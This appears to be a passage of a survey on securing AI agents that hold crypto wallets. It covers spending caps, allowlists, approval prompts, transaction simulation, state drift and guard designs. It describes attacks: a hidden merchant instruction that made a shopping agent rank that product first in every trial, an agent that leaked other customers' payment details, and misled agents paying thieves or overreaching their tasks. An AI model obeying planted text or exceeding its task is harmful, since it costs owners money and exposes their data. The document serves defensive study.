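The engine can also hold a request until the owner approves it. When it refuses a request because of a limit, it reports the current total and when the limit will allow more. This information helps an agent plan its payments, but it also lets a misled agent pay a thief in instalments that stay within the limit.

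A rule can also fail because the engine lacks information. According to Cobo's *Spend limits*, if no market price is available for a token, the engine skips the dollar limit and lets the operation proceed. An owner can avoid this by setting the limit in units of the token.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, argue that a policy engine can enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot. In their design, the agent attaches to each action a mathematical proof that it keeps the agreed terms, and a small program checks the proof before the action runs. A total budget can then be enforced without a separate limit on each payment. They proved that the terms hold even if the agent is malicious, provided that the descriptions of its tools are accurate, a condition that a fake bridge would violate.

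### What each control leaves open

The simplest control is a separate wallet with a low balance. A misled agent can lose everything in it but cannot reach the owner's other money. This protection weakens if the agent's earnings build up in the wallet, or if the owner's software automatically refills it after a theft.

A cap on each transaction limits the loss from a single mistake, but a thief can get round it by asking repeatedly. With only a $100 cap, an agent could empty a $2,000 wallet in 20 payments, perhaps within a minute. A daily cap prevents this, but if a $300 cap resets at midnight, the agent can send $300 just before midnight and another $300 just after. Cobo and MetaMask avoid this by counting spending over the 24 hours before each transaction.

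An allowlist can block even a small payment to a stranger, but a list of contracts and a list of recipients protect against different things. An owner who allows the USDC contract without restricting recipients has allowed USDC payments to anyone. Approvals have the same problem. Circle's contract list restricts which contracts the agent can call but not which spender an approval names, so the owner also needs a recipient rule. Some exchange functions also let the caller choose which address receives the purchased tokens, so an agent limited to one honest exchange could still send the proceeds of a swap to a thief.

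The policy language in Cobo's *Pact policies and completion conditions* can restrict individual functions and arguments, including the recipient of a swap. More detailed rules take more work to write, and any legitimate action the owner forgets to include will fail. An allowlist suits an agent with regular suppliers better than one that buys from new x402 sellers every day.

Even an exact approval stays open if the trade it was meant for never runs. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes combining an approval and a trade in one transaction where the blockchain and account support it, so that both succeed or both fail. Otherwise, the wallet submits them one after the other. Permit2, a shared contract that manages allowances for many tokens, lets the owner set an expiry time for each allowance, but a thief can still use the allowance before it expires.

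A temporary key limits how long an agent keeps its powers. Each Cobo pact must have at least one condition that ends it, such as reaching 12 transactions, 90 days or a total amount spent. The agent receives a credential tied to that pact and one wallet, and Cobo invalidates the credential as soon as the pact ends. Until then, a misled agent can still do anything the pact permits.

Owners can also revoke a credential early, but this only stops new requests. It does not recover a payment or cancel an allowance, and an unsubmitted permit stays usable until its deadline unless the owner uses up its serial number. So after an attack, the owner has to revoke the agent's access and the approvals it granted separately, and may have to move the remaining money if the agent could have signed a permit.

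### A $2,000 wallet with two caps

Suppose a wallet holds $2,000 in USDC, with a cap of $100 per transaction and $300 in any 24 hours. Nobody deposits more money, the caps count every way that money can leave, and an attacker controls all the agent's requests. The most the wallet can lose in d days is

maximum loss = min($2,000, $300 × d)

| Length of the attack | Caps allow | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
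| 1 day | $300 | $300 |
| 3 days | $900 | $900 |
| 6 days | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 7 days | $2,100 | $2,000, the whole balance |

The attacker needs three payments to take $300 in a day. The $100 cap on each payment doesn't reduce that loss, but it gives the owner three chances to notice. The daily cap gives the owner about a week to stop the attack before the wallet is empty. A weekly cap could reduce the week's loss to, for example, $500. Circle requires owners who set custom limits to include weekly and monthly caps.

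This calculation fails if the caps cover only transfers. Suppose the attacker gets the agent to sign an unlimited approval. The approval moves no money, so the policy engine adds $0 to the day's total. The spender can then take the whole $2,000 at once, plus anything the owner deposits before revoking the approval.

Circle prevents the simplest version of this attack by counting USDC approvals at their full amount, so an unlimited approval would exceed the $100 cap. An attacker could still take more than the daily limit at once. If an agent approved $100 for each of three different addresses every day, staying within the limit, the attacker could wait a week, then use all the approvals and take the full $2,000 in a few minutes. Circle's caps also cover only USDC and EURC, its euro token, and do not cancel allowances granted earlier.

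One of Cobo's caps on contract calls limits how much of the blockchain's own currency is sent with the call. A token approval sends none, so this cap doesn't restrict it. The owner can instead set a rule on the approval's arguments to limit the amount and the spender.

A permit can make a wallet's spending total inaccurate without any transaction from the wallet. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* states that its 24-hour limit does not yet count signatures such as those for Permit2, so a permit for 2,000 USDC would add nothing to the day's total. MetaMask may still stop the request through its separate threat scan.

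Cobo has separate rules for signed messages. These can restrict the token, spender and amount in a single permit, but they count signatures, not the total amount. An owner could allow three permits a day of up to $100 each, but that would add up to $300 to the $300 allowed in transfers.

A single permit can cover several tokens. When a Cobo rule checks every item in a batch against a list, the condition holds if any one item is on the list, so a permit that covers both an approved token and an unapproved one could pass. Limiting each batch to one item would prevent this.

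### Rules on a server and rules on the chain

The caps and lists described here run on company servers. A server can look up market prices, simulate a transaction and contact the owner. It can also refuse to sign a permit, if the agent has no other way to produce the signature. The owner has to trust the company to apply the rules correctly and keep the service running. Someone who obtains the full key elsewhere, or already holds an allowance, bypasses the server.

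If a smart-contract wallet enforces the rules instead, an attacker who takes over the company's server still cannot exceed a cap in the wallet's code, unless the server can change that cap. But the code cannot easily use outside information, such as whether a new supplier is a real business. It also cannot stop a spender from using an existing allowance.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing spending caps, approved recipients, time limits and revocation as close to the wallet as possible, and leaving matters of judgement, such as whether a permitted recipient is appropriate for a particular task, to off-chain software and people. The paper bases this recommendation on an argument about design, not on a comparison of losses under different arrangements.

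### Asking a person

A wallet can enforce human confirmation, which the instructions in CrAIBench could not. MetaMask's command-line tool pauses a flagged transaction until the owner approves it through an email link or the mobile app. If a misled agent tries to send $2,000 to a new address, the owner may notice that the payment is wrong even though it breaks no rule.

The owner cannot approve every payment without giving up most of the benefit of an agent. A typical x402 payment is too small to be worth a person's attention, and frequent approval requests make people less careful.

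Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic makes that check, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But the drop over a session is a good reason not to ask a wallet's owner to approve dozens of routine payments.

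People also seem to respond differently to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presented, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may have rejected plans because they wanted different work, not because they noticed a danger. Still, an owner may find it easier to review one budget for a task than 40 separate payments.

Settings that reduce the number of prompts can create other problems. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 people studied said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested standing rules on 113 people without a professional software background. Everyone supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group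 approved or rejected each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1). People in this group set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. They approved 133 of the 148 harmful or unwanted actions that went ahead. A day of 18 prompts may be too short to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured, and the agent overreached without an attacker. Still, the result shows that a rule gives little protection if it only asks a person who then approves the action.

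People also approve wallet requests they do not understand. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, asked 50 people what they look at before signing. 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few said they looked at the expiry time or the blockchain. In a second study, 30 people saw simulated MetaMask requests. Twelve signed an unlimited approval and 13 signed an ordinary one, even though the group rated the unlimited approval the riskiest of eight requests. A phishing request also got 12 signatures. No real money was at stake, which may have made people less careful.

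Qin and Duan then built a display that explains a signature in plain language and warns about risks. In a test with 128 people, those who used it identified risky signatures more accurately than those who saw an ordinary wallet screen, and found the task less demanding.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured which information helps people review an agent's requests. Eighty people reviewed requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Some requests looked harmless but broke the user's instructions because of an earlier step. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file that contained prohibited data.

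| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the last display over the log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

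A wallet could apply this by showing the owner's original request beside the decoded transaction, including the spender and the most it could take. Hossain and colleagues took the details from a trusted record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's description. This matters in a wallet too, because a misled agent may sincerely describe a theft as a fee.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a user's consent in signed documents called mandates. When the user is present for a purchase, an Intent Mandate states what the user wants, a Cart Mandate fixes the items and the price, and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. The user approves each one. If someone changes the price after the user signs, the signature no longer matches, and the merchant can reject the order.

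In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether a merchant could mislead a shopping agent before the user signs. They built an AP2 shopping system with four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten ordinary trials, it ranked products sensibly. Then, acting as a dishonest merchant, they hid an instruction in a product description to rank that product first. The system did so in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's requirements. The mandates were still valid, because a signature shows what the user approved but not how the agent chose it.

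In another ten trials, a malicious user asked the system for other customers' payment details. The system disclosed them in two trials and partly attempted to retrieve them in three more. The agent accepted the user's claim to be someone else, so a stronger signature on the payment would not have helped. The software that stores the details needs to check the user's identity itself.

These tests used one product request and a model that Google has since replaced. Because there were only ten trials, the true rate of data exposure could be from about 3% to 56%. The ranking result measures the system's recommendations, not purchases. A user could still reject the wrong shoes when reviewing the cart, though the studies of approval prompts suggest that many users would not look closely.

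Mandates protect a purchase from tampering by a relay after approval. The owner still needs a spending limit or an allowlist to protect against a fake shop that the agent has chosen.

### Three agent wallets compared

The makers' technical documentation shows how differently current wallets combine these controls.

| | MetaMask Agent Wallet | Circle agent wallet | Coinbase Agentic Wallet MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
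| Spending limit | The owner chooses a 24-hour limit at the first transaction | 100 USDC a month unless the owner changes it | The owner sets a maximum per payment and per session |
| Where the agent can send money | Listed addresses; others need approval | Any address, unless the owner adds lists | x402 services only |
| Request over the limit | The owner can approve it | Circle rejects it | The agent cannot raise the limit |
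| Main gap | The limit omits signatures such as Permit2 | Spenders can use existing allowances outside Circle's checks | The agent can pay a dishonest x402 seller |

The MetaMask column describes Guard Mode, the default if nobody chooses a mode during an automated setup. MetaMask's *Trading modes* also describes Beast Mode, which removes the allowlists and the 24-hour limit but still asks the owner about transactions that its scanner flags as malicious or risky. The agent cannot switch to Beast Mode without the owner's approval. MetaMask also covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it judged safe, while the other controls described here do not cover any losses.

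Guard Mode's limit can be too strict for an agent that trades. If the agent swaps $10 of USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for another token, MetaMask counts $20 as having left the wallet, although the owner still has roughly $10. Raising the limit to allow for this also raises the amount a thief could take.

Circle's default is the easiest to evaluate. An owner who leaves it unchanged risks about 100 USDC a month through covered transfers and approvals, compared with $2,000 in a week under the caps in the example. Circle's *Agent Wallets* advises people to start automated trading with small amounts. Circle's limits do not apply on test networks, so developers cannot try them there first.

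Coinbase's wallet gives the agent the fewest powers. The agent can pay x402 services but cannot transfer money to an arbitrary address, and only the owner can change the spending limits. Coinbase gives example limits of $0.05 per payment and $5 per session. A session limit restricts a day's losses only if the agent cannot keep starting new sessions. Even a small payment can still go to a fake seller, like those that models picked from a directory in Li and colleagues' tests.

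A company may offer several wallet arrangements, so its name is a poor guide to how much an agent can do. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes a second wallet that can send money to other addresses and trade tokens, with configurable caps. MetaMask also lets owners supply their own recovery phrase, which is then stored on the machine that runs the wallet software. MetaMask's Guard Mode limits do not apply there, and an agent that can read the phrase can sign anything.

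## Does checking a transaction before signing show what it will do?

A spending cap or an allowlist checks what a transaction requests, but the transaction may do something else when it runs. In Ghosh's test world, a fake exchange pool quotes a fair price and then pays out only 1% of it, and nothing in the request shows this.

A wallet can check what a transaction will do by running it on a copy of the chain's current state, including its contract code and balances. This is called simulation. The wallet records which tokens left, which arrived and which approvals changed, then discards the copy. For a $10,000 swap through the fake pool, the simulation would show $10,000 leaving and about $100 arriving.

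Somebody or something still has to judge that result. It may be the owner looking at a preview, a program with fixed rules, or a second language model that compares the transaction with the owner's request.

### What a simulation can miss

A transaction can run without error and still do the wrong thing. *Intent2Tx* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on plain-language requests reconstructed from real Ethereum transactions. It ran each model's transaction on a copy of the chain as it stood one block before the original, then compared the resulting balance changes with the original's. GPT-5.2's transactions ran without error in 61.8% of cases but produced the right changes in only 54.1%, so about one in eight of the transactions that ran did not do what was requested. When the model also saw three similar past transactions, that share fell to about one in sixteen. No attacker was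 involved in these errors, and a wallet that signed whenever a simulation succeeded would have signed all of them.

The check also has to cover the exact bytes that the signer signs. *DeepTx* (Liu, Li and Li, 2025) describes the theft of more than 400,000 ether, about $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A forged screen showed the operator a legitimate transaction, but the signed data carried out a privileged operation that let the thief withdraw the money. An agent faces the same danger if software between the simulation and the signer can replace the transaction.

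DeepTx simulates a transaction and has several models review it. The models are given the contract calls and token movements from the simulation, the code of the website that built the transaction, and blacklists of known scams. If they disagree, each model is given the others' answers and answers again, for up to three rounds, and then a vote weighted by confidence decides. On 12 phishing transactions, DeepTx flagged 89% on average over three runs. Without the website code and the blacklists, it flagged only 22%, even though it still had the simulation.

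The team attributes the drop to the missing website code, but they also removed the blacklists in the same test, so either change could have caused it. An agent that builds transactions through a programming interface has no website to examine, so DeepTx might protect it much less. The test included only two harmless transactions, too few to estimate how often the system raises false alarms.

### When the chain changes after the check

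A simulation uses the chain's state at the time of the check, but the transaction runs later, and any change in between is called state drift. The general problem has an older name in computer security, "time-of-check to time-of-use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that 56 of 66 tasks in AgentDojo, the agent benchmark used to compare CaMeL and PACE, included a step that relied on an earlier, possibly outdated reading. The figure counts tasks with a possible opening for attack, not successful attacks.

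On a public blockchain some drift is unavoidable, since other people's transactions change the state in every block. An attacker can also cause it deliberately:

- **Prices.** In a sandwich attack, a trader sees the agent's swap waiting in the public pool and buys the same token first, which raises the price. The agent then buys at the higher price, and the attacker sells.
- **Contract code.** The owner of a proxy contract replaces its code.
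- **Token fees.** The owner of a token raises its transfer fee.

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes how a person lost 143.45 ether, about $460,895, in a theft of this kind. A phishing site offered a free claim, and the wallet's simulation showed a tiny amount of ether arriving. The thieves then changed the data stored in their contract. The victim signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet.

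Scam Sniffer advises wallets to refresh their simulations and show how old each one is. A fresh simulation at signing would probably have revealed this theft, because the change came before the signature. It would not stop a thief who waits to make the change until the signed transaction is in the public pool. An agent can sign within a second of checking, so it is less exposed than a person to changes made before signing, but just as exposed to changes made afterward.

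Measurements on real transactions suggest that simulations often get the details wrong. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) compared the values that transactions wrote to the chain's storage with those they would have written if run on an earlier state of the chain. For transactions in decentralised finance (trading and lending through contracts), the overlap on Ethereum was 68.1% with the most recent state tested and 51.8% with a state five blocks older. On Base, it fell from 63.8% to 43.3%. Five blocks take about a minute on Ethereum but ten seconds on Base, so a simulation on Base becomes outdated sooner.

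Most of these differences are probably harmless, since a stranger's small trade in the same pool can change the numbers. But drift occasionally determines whether a transaction succeeds. *Becoming Immutable* (2025) compared competing versions of the same Ethereum blocks, in which different transactions came first. Of 717 swaps by ordinary users, 4.7% failed in at least one version that included them. Neither study measured how often attackers cause drift in order to steal.

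### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Ghosh's system, Proof-Gated Signing, turns the simulated result into conditions that the wallet checks again when the real transaction runs. The agent can only propose transactions. A separate program, the guard, holds the key and takes each proposal through five steps:

1. **Simulate.** The guard runs the proposed calls on a copy of the current state.
2. **Extract the effects.** It records the change in the wallet's balance of every asset with a known price, the allowances left over, the owners of any contracts the wallet owns, and the amounts that approved payees received.
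3. **Test the effects against a policy.** Money may go to ordinary accounts only if they are approved payees, and only up to a cap for each. No untrusted spender may keep an allowance, and the wallet must still own its contracts. Tokens without a known price may not move in or out. The transaction must also pass a limit on losses.
4. **Derive conditions.** The guard sets a minimum for each balance change and each payee's receipt, and a maximum for each allowance. It then proves that any outcome within these bounds also satisfies the limit on losses.
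5. **Enforce.** The guard signs a call that contains both the transaction and the conditions. The smart-contract wallet runs the transaction and checks the outcome. If any condition fails, it reverses everything.

The wallet runs the calls and checks the conditions in one transaction, so nobody can change the chain's state between the two steps. Even if the state has changed since the simulation, the transaction either stays within the proven bounds or has no effect beyond its fee.

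The limit on losses is

L ≤ sV + f

V is the value that left the wallet, and L is the loss, or V minus the value that arrived. Both exclude payments to approved payees. In the tests, s was 3% and f was $25, which leaves room for normal trading fees and price effects. A separate budget limits the total loss in a session to $5,000.

| | Honest pool | Fake pool |
|---|---|---|
| Value sent (V) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
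| Value returned | $9,850 | $100 |
| Loss (L) | $150 | $9,900 |
| Limit (3% of V, plus $25) | $325 | $325 |
| Decision | Passes | Refused |

The guard allows for its price data being off by up to 0.5% in either direction. In the worst case for the honest swap, the tokens sent are worth $10,050 and the tokens returned about $9,801. The $249 loss is below the $326.50 limit, so the swap still passes. The guard checks the whole range of prices with a solver, a program that searches for values that would break a rule. Ghosh notes that a simpler calculation would be enough for this policy. The solver is more useful for complicated rules, and when the guard refuses a transaction, the solver can give example prices at which the loss would be too high.

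Next, the guard sets the minimum return. It first tries $9,751.50, which is 1% less than the simulation showed. At the worst-case prices that would mean a loss of $347, more than the limit, so the guard sets the minimum to the full simulated amount instead. The swap will then revert if the price moves even slightly against the agent. By the same arithmetic, a $10,000 swap keeps the 1% allowance only if it costs less than about 1.3%. An owner who wants fewer swaps to revert would have to accept larger losses.

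Exchanges already let traders set a minimum return for a swap, and a sensible minimum would stop a sandwich attack. But the agent chooses the minimum, and a misled agent can set it to zero. The minimum also covers only one token in one swap, so it would not catch a small transfer to a thief that was hidden in the same batch of calls. The guard sets its own conditions, which cover every asset it tracks.

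### What 260 scenarios showed

Ghosh tested the system on a local chain, with a wallet holding about $1.85 million, in 140 harmful scenarios (14 groups of ten) and 120 harmless ones. A scenario was harmful if, without any defence, value reached an attacker or was destroyed, or if the wallet lost ownership of its vault. This definition does not depend on the guard's policy.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
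|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, no conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full system without receipt checks | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full system | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The full system outperformed simulation and the allowlist only in cases of drift, where the attacker changed something after the check. Of the 50 harmful scenarios with drift, simulation missed all 50 and the allowlist missed 40, while no attacker gained anything under the full system. In the other 90 harmful scenarios, the full system and simulation each prevented 81, and the allowlist prevented all 90. The allowlist did so well partly because most of the attacks went through unknown contracts, which it blocks. It therefore also refused every harmless swap through an honest pool that was not on its list.

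One group of drift attacks shows why the guard also checks what payees receive. The agent paid an approved payee in a token whose owner had set the transfer fee to zero. After the check, the owner raised the fee to between 30% and 90%. The wallet lost exactly the amount the simulation had predicted, so its balances looked correct, but the payee received only 10% to 70% of that amount. The first draft of the system credited the amount the agent intended to send and would have missed the shortfall. An audit found the flaw, and Ghosh added the receipt checks and this group of attacks.

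Attackers can read the guard's conditions in the public pool of pending transactions before the transaction runs. In ten scenarios, an attacker who read them and tried to move the price as far as they allowed found no profitable trade. The same attacker took $13,300 to $32,300 per scenario from an unguarded wallet. The guard's success depended on the trading pools' 0.3% fee, which the attacker had to pay twice. In general, a well-informed attacker could take up to roughly the 1% that the guard allows.

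The harmless scenarios apparently had no other traders moving prices between the check and the transaction. The 97.5% pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how many harmless swaps the conditions would cancel on a busy exchange, where prices move constantly. Ghosh considers measuring drift on real transactions the most valuable next step.

### Why a clean simulation misled the reviewer

Ghosh also tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a reviewer on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. In the first run, the model saw the decoded calls but not the simulated effects, and it approved all five deposits into the fake bridge, as described earlier. In the second run, it also saw the simulated effects. It prevented 58.3% of the harmful scenarios in both runs, compared with 93.3% for the full system on the same subset.

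The totals matched only because the simulation helped with one attack and hurt with two others. Each row covers five variants.

| Scenario | Model reviewer | Model reviewer with simulation | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake pool, prevented | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwich attack, prevented | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Contract code replaced after the check, prevented | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Token fee raised after the check, prevented | 0 | 0 | 5 |
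| Slow drain through many small losses, prevented | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless swap with no minimum return, passed | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The simulation showed the theft in the fake pool, and the model caught it every time. With the replaceable contract, the simulation ran before the owner switched the code, so it showed an ordinary swap at a fair price. The model refused three of the five transactions when it had no simulation, but approved all five when it was given this result. The simulation was accurate for the old code, but the model relied on it to judge a transaction that would run the new code.

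Five variants per attack is a small sample, but the same mechanism could plausibly affect any reviewer, including a person looking at a wallet's preview. A developer could try telling the reviewer whether the owner can replace the contract's code and how old the simulation is, though Ghosh did not test this.

The reviewer was better than simulation at spotting risk before any harm appeared. In the sandwich scenarios, the misled agent had set the minimum return to zero, and the reviewer refused all five swaps for that reason alone when it judged only the calls. It also refused all five harmless swaps with the same setting. Those refusals are false alarms by the test's definition, but they are a reasonable precaution for a wallet with no other protection.

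### What the guard leaves open

Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, so the 93.6% applies to these scenarios and is not an estimate for real use. Ghosh wrote three of the 14 attack groups to test the limits of the guarantee, which made the test harder. A rerun of all 1,300 combinations of scenario and defence gave identical results, which rules out luck in the original run but is not an independent replication.

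The nine attacks that succeeded were all slow drains. The attacker's pool paid 98.5% of a fair price, so each swap lost about 1.8% and stayed within the limit, and the agent made 20 to 30 swaps. The session budget kept each theft between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. An attacker who can make the agent start a new session gets a new budget.

Lowering the budget would reduce these thefts but also interrupt legitimate work, because ordinary trading costs count towards it. In a separate test with five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, the guard allowed 183 of the 200 transactions. The budget ran out in three sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions.

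Permits are never checked against the conditions, so an owner needs a separate control for them. The policy also lets a trusted exchange keep an unlimited approval. The guarantee ends when the transaction does, so it does not cover later use of that approval.

The guard blocks deposits into fake bridges, the lure that fooled both of Ghosh's wallet agents, but it also blocks deposits into genuine ones, because the loss rule treats the whole deposit as a loss. To use a bridge, the owner would have to approve it in advance, and protection against fake bridges would then depend on the quality of the owner's list.

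Attackers can also make transactions fail. This wastes the agent's fees and time but does not let attackers take more than the conditions allow.

The conditions add a median of about 41,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. That was 46% more than the small test transactions used without a guard. At an ether price of $2,500 and a moderate fee of 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit, the added gas costs $1.03. This is minor for a $10,000 swap but more than most x402 purchases are worth. Computation is usually far cheaper on networks such as Base. The guard took a median of 0.16 seconds to decide when the chain ran on the same machine, and a remote connection would take longer.

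### A trade can meet its minimum return and still be a bad one

A trade can lose money because of its own size, even without an attacker or drift. *DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied such trades. The price movement that a trade itself causes is called price impact, and it can be large even if nobody else trades. It differs from slippage, which is a price movement between the quote and the trade.

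Suppose a pool holds $100,000 worth of each of two tokens and charges a 0.3% fee. By the usual pool formula, an agent that sells $10,000 of one token receives about $9,066 of the other, a loss of 9.3%. The exchange's quote already includes this loss, so a slippage limit of 1% requires only $8,975, and the trade passes. Proof-Gated Signing would refuse the trade because it compares the result with outside prices, and the $934 loss exceeds the limit of $325.

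For its final test, *DeFiFlowBench* gave two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, 87 of its 207 requests for trading workflows and ran the resulting trades against a pool on a local chain. With each of three ordinary prompt styles, each model produced between 14 and 19 trades with a price impact above 5%. A prompt that explicitly asked for safe workflows led to no such trades, but most of those workflows were unusable as written, since only 33% of Gemini's and 7% of GPT's had all the required steps, settings and protections.

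The team's own system, Koan-Safe, repairs a workflow after the model has written it by adding missing protections, such as a rule that cancels a trade if the price impact is too high. On the same saved outputs, the workflows led to 14 to 17 dangerous trades without the repair and none with it. The best version also raised the share of complete workflows to 67%.

The repair added missing limits but left existing ones unchanged, however loose they were, so a workflow with a price-impact limit of 50% would count as protected. In a stress test of 36 combinations of trade size and limit, two dangerous trades went through. A revised version that also capped every limit at 3% let none through, but the team wrote it after seeing the failures. An owner has to check how strict an agent's limits are, as well as whether they exist.

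The models also tended to drop protections when the user's request included an instruction to skip safety checks. A planted web page could contain the same instruction, but Kumar and colleagues' benchmark did not test injected text.

### Checking that a transaction matches the request

A transaction can be harmless to the wallet's balance and still not be what the owner wanted. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in February 2026 that no single check can capture what a user intends. According to *Vitalik Buterin Explains How Crypto Can Protect Users* (Okoth, 2026), he proposed that users express their intent in several overlapping ways and that the system act only when all of them agree. One way is to state the expected outcome along with the action, much as Proof-Gated Signing does. Buterin would also use language models, but never as the only check on intent.

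*Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security* (Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbiter, a system that combines two of these checks, fixed rules and a language model. Suppose a user wants to swap 1,500 USDC for at least 0.50 WETH, a token version of ether, and the proposed transaction accepts 0.48. A fixed rule can compare the two numbers exactly. A model is better at judging whether the whole transaction fits a loosely worded request. Arbiter runs the simple rules first, stops at any critical failure, and sends the remaining questions to GPT-4o.

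The team tested Arbiter on 18,000 pairs of requests and transactions, based on real activity on one lending protocol and two exchanges. In a quarter of the pairs, the transaction matched the request. The team had altered the others, for example by replacing a token or loosening a price limit.

| Checker | Accuracy across the three protocols |
|---|---|
| Arbiter | 96.2% to 99.9% |
| Fixed rules alone | 44.1% to 83.2% |
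| GPT-4o with a single prompt | 61.5% to 69.2% |

A program that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time on the full dataset. If that figure was similar for each protocol, GPT-4o alone did worse. Asking it to reason in five stages did not reliably help, because mistakes about addresses and decimal places carried over from one stage to the next.

Arbiter wrongly accepted between 0.1% and 3% of the bad transactions and took five to seven seconds per decision. It would probably be less accurate against real attackers, because the same team created the bad transactions and designed the checks, and most of the bad transactions differed from a correct one in only one property. Experts have to build a separate set of checks for each protocol. Arbiter reads a transaction's details without running it, so it can confirm that an agent asked for the right swap but not that the swap will still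 be a good one when it runs.

A check is also useless if the wallet then signs a different transaction, as happened at Bybit. Kumar and colleagues describe a design by Karanjai and colleagues, Policy-Attested Contract Execution (PACE), that addresses this. (It is unrelated to the PACE that traces untrusted data through an agent's tool calls.) A policy checker signs a decision that ties together the approved request, the simulation report and the exact bytes of the transaction, and a smart-contract wallet enforces it. Replacing the transaction after the check would invalidate the approval. But the same bytes can have a different effect once a price has moved or an owner has replaced a contract's code, so the wallet would still need to check the outcome.
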